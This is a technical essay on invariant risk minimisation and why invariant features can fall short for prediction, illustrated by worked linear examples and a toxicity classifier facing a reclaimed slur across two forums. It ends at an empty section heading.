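# Invariant risk minimisation when training environments do not overlap: why invariant features can be insufficient for optimal prediction

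## What invariant risk minimisation assumes about its training environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a predictive model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, years or online forums. Ordinary training pools the sources and uses whatever predicts the label on average. IRM keeps only the features whose relation to the label is the same in every source, on the reasoning that a relation that held in all the training sources will probably hold in a new one.

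Suppose a classifier is trained to flag toxic comments using data from two forums. In one forum, members of a minority greet each other with a slur they have reclaimed, and the moderators leave these comments up. In the other, the same word is used as abuse, sometimes in an identical sentence, and the moderators remove it. The classifier can't learn a single meaning for the word because the correct label for the same text depends on the forum.

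Deployed systems make errors when the meaning of a word depends on who is using it. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang in which every example counts as harmless, one hate-speech classifier marked 7.81% of the examples as toxic and another marked 31.16%. One of the terms is a misogynistic insult in mainstream English and high praise in the slang. According to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), whether the use of a slur is harmful sometimes depends on who the speaker is. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that models tended to read the author as an outsider, and that interpretations of reclaimed slurs differ within communities as well as between them.

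Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* for a different problem. Their opening example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape, because most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass. Grass does not make an animal a cow, whereas the slur does bear on whether a comment is toxic in both forums, though in opposite directions. Whether IRM suits the forums depends on what it assumes.

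### Environments and the worst case

Each forum is an *environment*: one source or condition of data, with its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The superscript $e$ is the index of the environment. For a predictor $f$ and a loss function $\ell$, which measures how wrong a prediction is, the risk in environment $e$ is the expected loss:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$$

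Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, picks the predictor with the lowest average risk over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$. IRM aims at a different quantity, the *out-of-distribution risk*:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains the training environments and every other environment that may occur, including ones from which nobody has collected data.

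Minimising the maximum risk across environments is a strict criterion, and Arjovsky (2021) discusses the alternatives in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. Someone who knew how likely each future environment was could minimise the average risk instead, but he objects that such knowledge rarely comes as a usable probability distribution. He concedes that a single hard environment can dominate the maximum, so that two predictors with the same risk there count as equal even if one is worse everywhere else. He also says that ERM is essentially the best option when new environments come from the same process as the training ones, average error is what matters, and nothing further is known about the data. A company that moderates many similar forums may be fairly close to that situation, and should decide whether it wants worst-case protection before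 considering whether IRM provides it.

### The objective and the penalty

IRM splits the predictor into two functions. The *representation* $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and the *classifier* $w$ turns the features into a prediction (the name covers regression too). For the cows and camels, a good $\Phi$ would extract the shape of the animal and drop the landscape. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

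The expression $w \circ \Phi$ means "apply $\Phi$, then $w$", and $\bar{w}$ ranges over all classifiers the method allows. The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each training environment separately. IRM selects the pair $(\Phi, w)$ with the lowest total loss among those that satisfy the constraint. Without the constraint, the objective is the same as ERM's.

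Computing this directly is awkward, since every environment adds an optimisation problem inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a penalised version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \cdot \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

$\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1.0. Fixing $w$ loses no generality in the linear case, because $\Phi$ can incorporate any linear map the classifier would have applied. The gradient $\nabla$ is the rate at which the risk in environment $e$ changes as the multiplier moves away from 1.0. For a convex loss such as the squared error, a gradient of zero means that no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in that environment. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly nonzero gradients are penalised. At $\lambda =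 0$ IRMv1 is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows its solutions approach those of IRM with a linear classifier.

This is a narrower test than the original constraint, because it compares $w$ only with other linear classifiers. A representation that outputs zero for every input passes it in every environment, since every linear classifier then gives the same output. Only the loss term rules out such solutions.

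### A cause and an effect of the label

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with two features, one of which causes the label while the other is caused by it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

Each $N(0, \cdot)$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and the variance given. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression can use the cause $X_1$, the effect $X_2$ or both. If it uses both, the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. These coefficients and the mean squared errors below follow from the three equations.

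| Features used | Coefficients at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients at $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Error at 10 | Error at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments, but it also has by far the largest error. ERM on the pooled data, with equal amounts from each environment, gives $0.0625\,X_1 + 0.9375\,X_2$, which depends almost entirely on the effect, while IRM gives $X_1$.

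The IRMv1 penalty on a linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ is zero only when its gradient is zero in both environments, which requires $b = 0$ and either $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. The zero predictor has twice the loss of $X_1$, so $X_1$ is the better of the two. At any finite $\lambda$, however, the minimum of IRMv1 lies elsewhere. For $\lambda = 10{,}000$ it is roughly $0.98\,X_1 + 0.12\,X_2$, because a small weight on $X_2$ greatly reduces the loss and adds very little penalty. So even in the example that motivates the method, with unlimited data, a large penalty weight leaves some of the effect, $X_2$, in the predictor.

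Accepting an error of 10 when 0.91 is available makes sense because $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains environments with interventions on $X_2$. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues let an environment replace the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2 \leftarrow 10^6$. The pooled ERM predictor is then off by more than 900,000, while the error from predicting with $X_1$ alone stays at $\sigma^2$. Since these interventions can be arbitrarily large, every linear predictor with any weight on $X_2$ has infinite out-of-distribution risk.

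The case for dropping the effect, $X_2$, depends on allowing new environments to tamper with it. Suppose none do, and they differ only in $\sigma^2$. The pooled ERM predictor then has lower error than the invariant predictor whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.88, a range that includes both training environments, even though its coefficients are optimal only at $\sigma^2 = 15$. Anyone considering IRM should therefore be able to name a way in which the link from label to effect could break. This is easy for the grass behind the cows, but it may not be for a feature that the label produces through a stable physical process.

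### A fixed mechanism

IRM's most important assumption about the world is its limit on which interventions can occur. Arjovsky and colleagues define a *valid intervention* as a change to one or more of the equations that generate the data, subject to three conditions. The causal graph must stay free of cycles. The expected label given its direct causes must stay the same, that is, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$, where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ denotes those causes (the "parents" of $Y$). The variance of the label given its causes must stay within a finite range. The set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ consists of all environments that valid interventions can produce.

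Under this definition, the causes of the label can become more or less frequent, the labels can become noisier, and the effects of the label can change arbitrarily. In the forums, one community may use more insults than another or have more careless moderators. The average label for given values of its causes must stay the same, because arbitrary changes to it would make prediction impossible. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under this condition, three properties of a predictor are equivalent: it is invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, it has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, and it predicts from the direct causes of the label alone.

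The thesis adds that the causal predictor is the *only* invariant one if all interventions that leave $Y$ alone can occur. With fewer kinds of intervention, more predictors count as invariant. In the two-feature example, if only the spread of $X_1$ changes between environments and both noise terms stay the same, the best prediction from $X_1$ and $X_2$ together is the same everywhere, and IRM would keep $X_2$, the effect of $Y$. A feature is therefore "invariant" if the expected label given that feature is the same in every environment under consideration, whether or not the feature is a cause of the label.

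A *mechanism shift* is a change between environments in how the causes of the label determine it, which violates the condition on the expected label. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) calls this concept drift, and one of its examples is language whose connotations differ between communities. The reclaimed slur is such a case, because the word is among the causes of the label in both forums but the expected label given the word differs between them. IRM discards this kind of cause along with the spurious features, since its constraint depends only on whether a relation varies.

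Even where the mechanism is fixed, the training environments must differ enough to expose the spurious features. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so every relation in the dataset looks invariant. For linear models with $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee needs more than $d - r + d/r$ environments that are not too nearly collinear. In the two-feature example with $r = 1$, this means more than three environments, although two were enough there. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments often suffice in their experiments. They could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear representations.

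### Shared support

The *support* of a distribution is the region where it puts positive probability. Environments have *support overlap* if they put probability on the same region of the input space or of the feature space. This enters IRM through a short remark after the definition of an invariant predictor. For the squared error and the cross-entropy, the best classifier is a conditional expectation, so the constraint amounts to

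$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ *in the intersection of the supports* of $\Phi(X^e)$ and $\Phi(X^{e'})$. Where only one environment has data there is nothing to compare, and if the intersection has no points at all, the condition is empty and any representation satisfies it.

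Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, illustrate the problem with photographs of birds in one environment and sketches of birds in another. If even an ideal representation maps the photographs and sketches to distant parts of the feature space, they expect no advantage from IRM. The relevant overlap is between features, after $\Phi$ has been applied. Environments that share inputs also share features, because $\Phi$ maps identical inputs to identical features. But environments can share features without sharing inputs. Hardly any two photographs match pixel by pixel, yet two collections of photographs may contain the same animal shapes. IRM therefore does not strictly need overlap in the raw data, but one can judge the overlap it does need only after choosing or learning a representation.

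Applying what IRM has learned also depends on a second kind of overlap, between the training environments and the one where the model will be used. A simple bound in the thesis shows why. Suppose the distribution of the label given the features differs by at most $\delta_{INV}$ between any two environments (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event), the loss never exceeds $C$, and the expected training loss is at most $\delta_{ERR}$ at every feature value. Then the test loss is at most $\delta_{ERR} + C\,\delta_{INV}$. A mild mechanism shift therefore raises the bound only in proportion to its size. But the bound relies on the limit on training loss holding at every feature value, so it isn't useful for a test environment full of features that never occurred in training.

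*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows when this second kind of overlap is necessary. Linear regression does not need it, because a straight line fitted on one range of the invariant features remains correct on any other. For linear classification, the paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee generalisation if the support of the invariant features may change between training and test, since several boundaries can separate the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere. Toxicity detection is a classification task, so the regression result does not apply to it.

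### Sufficient features

A representation can pass every check so far and still predict badly. The invariant features are *sufficient* if they carry all the information that the input has about the label, that is, if $Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi(X^e)$, where $\perp$ denotes independence.

The literature uses a weaker and a stronger form of this assumption. Ahuja and Wang require sufficiency only in *some* environment in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Together with invariance, this makes the invariant predictor optimal in the worst case. For the squared loss, the proof uses the 2020 paper's assumption that the variance of the label given the invariant features is the same in every environment, so the invariant predictor has the same risk in all of them. No predictor can have lower risk in the environment where the features are sufficient, so every predictor's worst-case risk is at least as high as the invariant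 predictor's. Choraria and colleagues' 2023 paper states the assumption for *all* environments. This is needed for the invariant predictor to be the best available in each environment, which is a much stronger requirement than worst-case optimality.

The two-feature example satisfies only the weak version. $X_1$ is sufficient in an environment that fixes $X_2$ at a constant, but not in the training environments, where $X_2$ carries information about the noise in $Y$ that $X_1$ lacks. As a result, a predictor can be optimal in the worst case and still have 11 and 21 times the attainable error on the training environments. Whether invariant features are "insufficient for optimal prediction" therefore depends on whether the goal is to minimise error in the worst case or on the training environments.

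The insufficiency of invariant features is not by itself an argument against IRM. Colored MNIST, a standard test for the method, consists of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label in training, but the correlation is reversed in the test environment. Ahuja and colleagues compared several versions in 2020, including two that differ in whether the digit is sufficient to predict the label. In the first, the label depends on the digit alone and the colour correlates with the label only through the selection of examples, so the digit is sufficient. With 60,000 training samples, ERM had a test error of 8.15% and IRM 9.62%. In the second, which follows the original design by Arjovsky and colleagues, noise flips a quarter of the labels and the colour follows the flipped label. The colour therefore carries information about the flips that the digit does not, so the digit is not sufficient.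 Here ERM had a test error of 71.96% and IRM 32.78%.

So IRM gained even though the invariant features were insufficient in training, because the test environment was built to reverse the relationship between colour and label. That setting strongly favours a method that ignores colour. In the forums, IRM would instead discard what the slur means in each community, and that information is likely to remain as useful for prediction there as it is now.

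### Two meanings of "overlap"

The term "overlap" has caused some confusion between these assumptions. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) write in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* that IRM assumes constant causal components across environments or, alternately, that the data overlap. In their introduction, they say that a constant conditional expectation intuitively means that the distributions overlap. But a constant mechanism and a shared support are different properties. Two forums may share a vocabulary but mean different things by it, in which case the support is shared but the mechanism varies. The mechanism can also be constant without shared support, as when forums apply the same standard of toxicity in dialects that share almost no words.

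Their main experiment changes both properties with a single parameter, $\delta$. Each environment has two classes of points on a line. The class centres are at 1 and 2 in the first environment, and both move up by $\delta$ with each further environment. A larger $\delta$ pushes the inputs of different environments apart. It also changes which label goes with a given input. At $\delta = 1$, a point near 2 belongs to the upper class in the first environment and to the lower class in the next. The paper describes $\delta$ as controlling cross-environmental overlap, but a poor result at large $\delta$ could come from the distance between the inputs, the contradictory labels, or both.

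"Support overlap" refers to regions of probability that environments share, and "mechanism shift" to a change in how causes act. They need separate names because a mechanism shift is visible in the data only where environments share support. There, the same feature value comes with different labels in different environments, and larger samples make the disagreement clearer. Without shared support, more data from the same environments will not produce this evidence.

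Fixing one failure can also cause the other. Adding the forum's name to the input makes the mechanism fixed again, because the expected label given the word *and* the forum no longer depends on the dataset. But every input then belongs to exactly one environment. If $\Phi$ keeps the forum's name, the supports no longer intersect, which leaves no shared values on which to test the IRM constraint. A variable that takes several values within each forum, such as whether the author belongs to the group in question, would avoid this. However, that variable would have to be obtained somehow, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* warns against predicting authors' identities for this purpose because doing so supports surveillance.

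## What IRM learns when causes act differently in different environments

Suppose the two forums share their whole vocabulary and disagree only about the slur, which raises the toxicity of a comment in one and lowers it in the other. Plain insults make a comment more toxic in both. In their 2023 paper, Choraria and colleagues represent this kind of mechanism shift with three features, extending the two-feature example of Arjovsky and colleagues:

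$$x_1, x_2 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad y \leftarrow x_1 + c\,x_2 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad x_3 \leftarrow y + N(0,1)$$

The number $c$ is 1 in some environments and $-1$ in others, and $\sigma^2$ can also differ between environments. In the forum example, $x_1$ would measure plain insults, $x_2$ the use of the slur, and $x_3$ an effect of toxicity, such as angry replies. Toxicity is a score rather than a yes-or-no label, to keep the arithmetic simple.

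### A cause that changes sign

Setting $\sigma^2 = 1$ in the equations gives the mean squared errors of four predictors. The last column shows their errors in a new environment that reverses the effect, so that $x_3 = -y$ plus noise.

| Predictor | Error at $c = 1$ | Error at $c = -1$ | Error if $x_3$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1 + c\,x_2$, with the right $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
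| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 5 | 1 or 5 |
| $\tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 7.8 |

The bottom row shows the predictor that least squares finds on the pooled data when both values of $c$ are equally common. It gives $x_2$ no weight, because the positive and negative contributions cancel, and it relies mostly on $x_3$. IRM returns $x_1$, which avoids the error of 7.8 but has an error of 2, whereas a predictor that knew $c$ would have an error of 1.

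In this example, ordinary least squares would also drop $x_2$ and return $x_1$ if $x_3$ were unavailable. The two methods give different predictors when the environments are unbalanced. If three quarters of the pooled data had $c = 1$, least squares on the two causes would give $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, with errors of 1.25 in the common environment and 3.25 in the rare one. IRM would still return $x_1$, because its constraint applies to each environment separately. Only a method that uses information about $c$, for instance by grouping environments that share its value, can achieve an error of 1 in both environments.

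IRM also needs more than the change in $c$ to get rid of $x_3$. If every environment had $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best prediction from $x_1$ and $x_3$ together would be the same under either sign of $c$. The pooled predictor in the bottom row would then satisfy the IRM constraint exactly, and IRM would return it. What exposes $x_3$ is variation in $\sigma^2$. For a linear predictor $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + a_3x_3$, the IRMv1 gradient is zero when

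$$\sigma^2 A + a_3^2 = 0,$$

where $A$ depends on $c$ and the coefficients but not on $\sigma^2$. Two environments with the same $c$ and different $\sigma^2$ can both satisfy this only if $a_3 = 0$. A third environment with the opposite $c$ then removes $x_2$. So in this model the variation that removes the spurious feature and the variation that removes the informative cause come from different sources, and a dataset may contain one without the other. Two forums that disagree about a slur but are alike in everything else would cost IRM the slur without teaching it to ignore the angry replies.

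### The constraint for independent causes

A more general model shows which causes IRM drops. Choraria and colleagues leave out effects of the label and assume that the learner observes the causes directly. There are $n$ causes, independent of each other, with mean zero and variance one in every environment. The label is

$$y^e = w_1^e x_1 + w_2^e x_2 + \dots + w_n^e x_n + \epsilon$$

The vector $W^e = (w_1^e, \dots, w_n^e)$ describes the mechanism in environment $e$. The first weight equals $w_{inv}$ in every environment, and the others may vary. The predictor is $\Phi^\top x$, so $\Phi$ is now a vector of coefficients.

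For the squared error, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Phi^\top x - y^e)\,\Phi^\top x\big] = 2\,(\Phi - W^e)^\top \Phi$$

The right-hand side is so simple because the causes are uncorrelated with unit variance, and because the noise is independent of them. Setting it to zero in every environment gives the constraint:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\Phi_i^2 - w_i^e\,\Phi_i\right) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

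For linear predictors, this result does not depend on testing only a single multiplier. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that one can split a linear predictor $v$ into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in each of them. Here that condition yields the same equation.

The constraint can also be written as $\|\Phi\|^2 = W^e \cdot \Phi$. Take two environments $e$ and $e'$. The left-hand side is the same for both, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

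$$(W^e - W^{e'}) \cdot \Phi = 0$$

$\Phi$ must be orthogonal to every difference between the environments' weights. Moving from environment $e'$ to environment $e$ changes the expected label of a given input $x$ by $(W^e - W^{e'})^\top x$, and the constraint requires the prediction to be uncorrelated with that change. If only the second weight differs between two environments, the difference points along the second axis, so $\Phi_2$ must be zero.

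Several $\Phi$ usually satisfy the constraint, and IRM takes the one with the lowest loss. For any of them, the error in environment $e$ equals $\|W^e\|^2 - \|\Phi\|^2$ plus the variance of the noise, so the longest $\Phi$ has the lowest loss. This is $u$, the point nearest to the origin on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through all the weight vectors $W^e$. Because $u$ is the nearest point, it is orthogonal to all the differences between the weight vectors, and it satisfies the constraint. Any other $\Phi$ that satisfies the constraint has $W^e \cdot \Phi = u \cdot \Phi$, since $W^e$ and $u$ differ only in directions orthogonal to $\Phi$. Hence $\|\Phi\|^2 = u \cdot \Phi \le \|u\|\,\|\Phi\|$, so $\Phi$ is no longer than $u$, and has the same length only if $\Phi = u$.

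With equal amounts of data per environment, ERM returns the average of the weight vectors, while IRM returns the point nearest to the origin on the surface through them. In the forums, the weight vectors over the two causes are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The line through them comes closest to the origin at $(1, 0)$, which is also their average, so the two methods agreed once $x_3$ was excluded.

### When IRM drops every varying cause

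Choraria and colleagues conclude from the constraint that IRM discards all causes whose weights vary. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the training data include an environment in which *all* the varying weights are zero, so that $W^e = (w_{inv}, 0, \dots, 0)$. According to the lemma, the only $\Phi$ that then satisfies the constraint is $(w_{inv}, 0, \dots, 0)$.

As stated, this is slightly too strong. The zero predictor always satisfies the constraint as well, and there can be others. With weights $(1,0,0)$ in one environment and $(1,1,1)$ in another, $\Phi = (0.5,\ 0.354,\ -0.354)$ passes in both up to rounding, although it uses two varying causes. The published proof sets $\Phi_1 = w_{inv}$ early on, by appeal to the loss, and after that step the argument is correct. A version that uses the loss openly is short:

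1. In the environment where the varying weights are zero, the constraint reads $\|\Phi\|^2 = w_{inv}\,\Phi_1$. The right-hand side is at most $|w_{inv}|\,\|\Phi\|$, so $\|\Phi\| \le |w_{inv}|$. Equality with $|w_{inv}|$ requires $\Phi = (w_{inv}, 0, \dots, 0)$.
2. This $\Phi$ satisfies the constraint in all the other environments too, since $w_{inv}^2 - w_{inv}\,w_{inv} = 0$ whatever the remaining weights are.
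3. Among the $\Phi$ that satisfy the constraint, the longest has the lowest loss. IRM therefore returns $(w_{inv}, 0, \dots, 0)$.

So the lemma holds for what IRM returns, though not for everything the constraint permits.

The assumption that some training environment gives every varying cause a weight of zero is strong. In the forum example, this environment would be a community where no word with a contested meaning has any bearing on toxicity. Choraria and colleagues describe the assumption as standard, but Ahuja and colleagues, whom they cite, require such an environment only somewhere in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, not in the training data. If there are five varying causes and each independently has a weight of 0 or 1 with equal probability, all five are zero in a given environment with probability 1/32, and the chance that 20 training environments include such a case is still less than half.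 If the weight of any varying cause can never be zero, no such environment exists.

IRM can drop all the varying causes even if none of the training environments gives them zero weight. For example, IRM still returns $x_1$ when the training forums have $c = 1$ and $c = -1$. The exact requirement is that $(w_{inv}, 0, \dots, 0)$ lies on the surface through the training environments' weight vectors. Six environments are enough for five varying causes if the differences between their weight vectors point in five independent directions.

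With fewer environments than that, IRM may keep causes whose weights vary. Take three causes and two environments, with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. In forum terms, both communities object to plain insults, one of them also objects to a second word, and the other objects to a third word instead. The difference between the weight vectors is $(0, 1, -1)$, so the constraint requires only that the second and third coefficients be equal. The point nearest to the origin on the line through the two vectors is

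$$\Phi = \left(1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is the IRM solution and also the average of the weight vectors, so ERM returns the same predictor. Both methods give each contested word half its weight in both forums. With unit noise, the error is 1.5 in each environment, compared with 2 for the first cause alone. The gradient penalty is exactly zero. If the causes are Gaussian, the expected label given this prediction is the same in both environments, so the combination counts as an invariant feature under the definition used here, even though two of the causes in it do not.

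A model can therefore have a penalty of zero and still use causes that are not stable. If a third forum had weights $(1, -1, 0)$, the predictor above would have an error of 3.5, while a predictor using only the first cause would have an error of 2.

More training environments would prevent this, but they can also increase IRM's error. Suppose a third forum has weights $(1, 1, 1)$, so that both contested words are abusive there. The predictor $(1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ has an error of 1.5 on this forum, as it does on the other two, and no contested word has a negative weight in any forum. But once the third forum is in the training data, the differences between environments cover both contested words, and IRM has to drop them. Its errors rise to 2, 2 and 3, whereas ERM, retrained on all three forums, has errors of about 1.56, 1.56 and 1.22. Choraria and colleagues describe the trade-off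 in general terms, as access to more domains in exchange for a smaller set of features that the constraint allows.

### Small differences and the penalty weight

The orthogonality condition does not account for how much the weights differ between environments. Let the weights be $(1, 1)$ in one environment and $(1, 1 + \delta)$ in the other. For $\delta = 0$, IRM returns $x_1 + x_2$, with an error of 1 if the noise has unit variance. For any other $\delta$, however small, the exact constraint forces $\Phi_2 = 0$, and the error jumps to about 2. Keeping $x_2$ at its average weight would add only $\delta^2/4$ to the error.

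This is in some tension with Arjovsky and colleagues' argument that IRM should be robust to mild misspecification and return an approximately invariant solution when the data are approximately invariant. The predictor $x_1$ is invariant, but a user who wanted that robustness would probably not expect to lose a cause because its weight changed from 1 to 1.001.

IRMv1 with a finite penalty weight $\lambda$ is more forgiving. When $\lambda$ is large and $\delta$ is small, the coefficient that minimises the IRMv1 objective depends on the product $\lambda\delta^2$:

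| $\lambda\delta^2$ | $\delta$ if $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | Coefficient on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, a 3% difference in a cause's weight between environments halves its coefficient, and a 10% difference nearly eliminates it. Choraria and colleagues say they keep $\lambda$ at 100 or 1,000 so that the penalty dominates the loss. Because $\lambda$ determines how large a mechanism shift the model will tolerate, users could choose it with that in mind.

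Sampling error can produce differences of the same size. With 1,000 points per environment and unit noise, a cause's estimated weights in two environments with identical mechanisms typically differ by about 0.045. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, this is enough to distort the coefficients of causes whose effects are the same in every environment.

### A simulation with twenty features

Choraria and colleagues check the lemma with simulated data. The input consists of two blocks of ten features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the label is

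$$y = X_1^\top W_1 + c\,X_2^\top W_2 + \epsilon$$

The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and stay fixed across environments. Each of the four environments has 1,000 points. The standard deviation $e$ of the features and the noise is 0.2, 1, 2 or 5, depending on the environment. $X_2$ is a cause of the label in two environments ($c = 1$) and irrelevant in the other two ($c = 0$). The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1,000, phased in over the first 4,000 epochs of training.

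The measure of success is the length of the learned coefficients for each block divided by the length of the true ones. This ratio is one if the predictor gives the block its full weight and zero if it ignores the block. In Choraria and colleagues' plot of the ratios, averaged over random draws of the weights, IRM suppresses $X_2$, as the lemma predicts.

Environments with a large $e$ dominate the pooled data because their features have larger variance. Ordinary least squares would therefore give $X_2$ a ratio of 0.97 if the two environments with the largest $e$ had $c = 1$, and 0.03 if the two with the smallest $e$ did. The ratio would average one half over all the ways of assigning $c$ to the environments. Strong suppression of $X_2$ is therefore informative if the results are averaged over different assignments, but much less so if the assignment favoured $c = 0$ in the dominant environments.

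The experiment, which the paper calls a sanity check, confirms the lemma in a case where its assumption holds, since all the varying weights are zero in two of the four environments. It includes no environment with $c = -1$ and no variable caused by the label, which IRM ought to remove. It also measures the length of coefficient vectors, which does not show whether they point in the right direction, and does not measure prediction error. The evidence that discarding varying causes hurts predictions therefore comes from the algebra above and from experiments on real data, where the mechanism is unknown.

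### Is the invariant cause best in the worst case?

A defender of IRM can accept all of this and reply that the method aims to minimise the worst-case error across environments, not the error in each one. If $c$ can take any value, a predictor that relies on $x_2$ will do badly in some environment. Choraria and colleagues themselves say that $x_1$ minimises the out-of-distribution error in their three-feature example.

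We exclude $x_3$, assuming that some future environment will alter it, and keep all variances at one. For $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, the defence is correct. The predictor $x_1$ has an error of 2 in both environments. In an equal mixture of the two, the contributions of $x_2$ cancel, so no predictor based on $x_1$ and $x_2$, linear or not, has a lower error than $x_1$. Any such predictor therefore has an average error of at least 2 across the two environments, so its larger error is also at least 2.

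Now let $c$ be 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. The word is mildly abusive in one forum and severely abusive in the other, so its effect has the same sign in both. The constraint still forces $\Phi_2 = 0$ because the weights differ, and IRM returns $x_1$ as before, with errors of 2 and 10. The predictor $x_1 + 1.5\,x_2$ has errors of 1.25 and 3.25. It is better in both environments, and therefore better than $x_1$ under any criterion by which lower errors are better. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error is $x_1 + 2\,x_2$, which has an error of 2 in each environment.

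The defence relies on a general worst-case optimality theorem, Proposition 1 of Ahuja and colleagues. The theorem requires that the label's variance given the invariant features be the same in every environment, and that those features be sufficient in at least one. In this model, the expected label given $x_1$ is always $x_1$, but the variance given $x_1$ is $c^2 + 1$, and $x_1$ is sufficient only where $c = 0$. The table applies the two conditions to four sets of possible environments.

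| Possible values of $c$ | Same variance given $x_1$? | Is $x_1$ sufficient somewhere? | Worst error of $x_1$ | Lowest possible worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1, 1$ | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| $-1, 0, 1$ | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| $1, 3$ | no | no | 10 | 2 |
| $0, 1, 3$ | no | yes | 10 | 3.25 |

None of these sets meets both conditions, and no set in which $c$ takes more than one value could, because sufficiency needs $c = 0$ and the variance would then change with $c$. The proposition therefore never covers a mechanism shift in this model, although its conclusion is still true in the upper two rows. The best coefficient on $x_2$ is the midpoint between the smallest and largest possible values of $c$, so dropping $x_2$ is optimal only if that midpoint is zero. The row with $c = 0, 1, 3$ meets the assumption of Lemma 1, so IRM is certain to return $x_1$, whose worst error there is about three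 times the smallest achievable.

Whether the defence applies depends on how much the user knows about the direction of a cause's effect. A user who doesn't know whether a word will be hostile or friendly in the next community has reason to ignore it. But if the word is hostile everywhere and only the degree varies, ignoring it is a mistake by IRM's own standard.

The comparison also assumes a limit on the inputs, which the definition of a valid intervention does not impose. If $c$ can take two values and the variance of $x_2$ can grow without bound, every predictor, including $x_1$, has an infinite worst-case error, so the criterion cannot rank them.

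### Correlated causes

Even with $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, the defence relies on $x_1$ and $x_2$ being independent. Words in a comment are rarely independent, since a person who writes one insult is more likely to write another. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation $\rho$ in both environments, the expected label given $x_1$ is $(1 + c\rho)\,x_1$, because $x_1$ helps predict $x_2$. This expectation differs between the environments, so $x_1$ is no longer an invariant feature, although its causal effect on the label has not changed.

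The nonzero linear predictor that satisfies the constraint is $x_1 - \rho\,x_2$, which removes from $x_1$ the part it shares with $x_2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, its errors are 3.25 at $c = 1$ and 1.25 at $c = -1$. The predictor $x_1$ would still have an error of 2 in both environments and would still be optimal in the worst case, by the same averaging argument as before, but IRM cannot return it. In the forums, IRM would subtract points for the slur in both communities, including the one where it is abuse. A single contested cause can thus distort the coefficients of other causes that correlate with it, so IRM keeps the stable causes and drops the rest only when the causes are independent.

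### What the optimality theorems hold fixed

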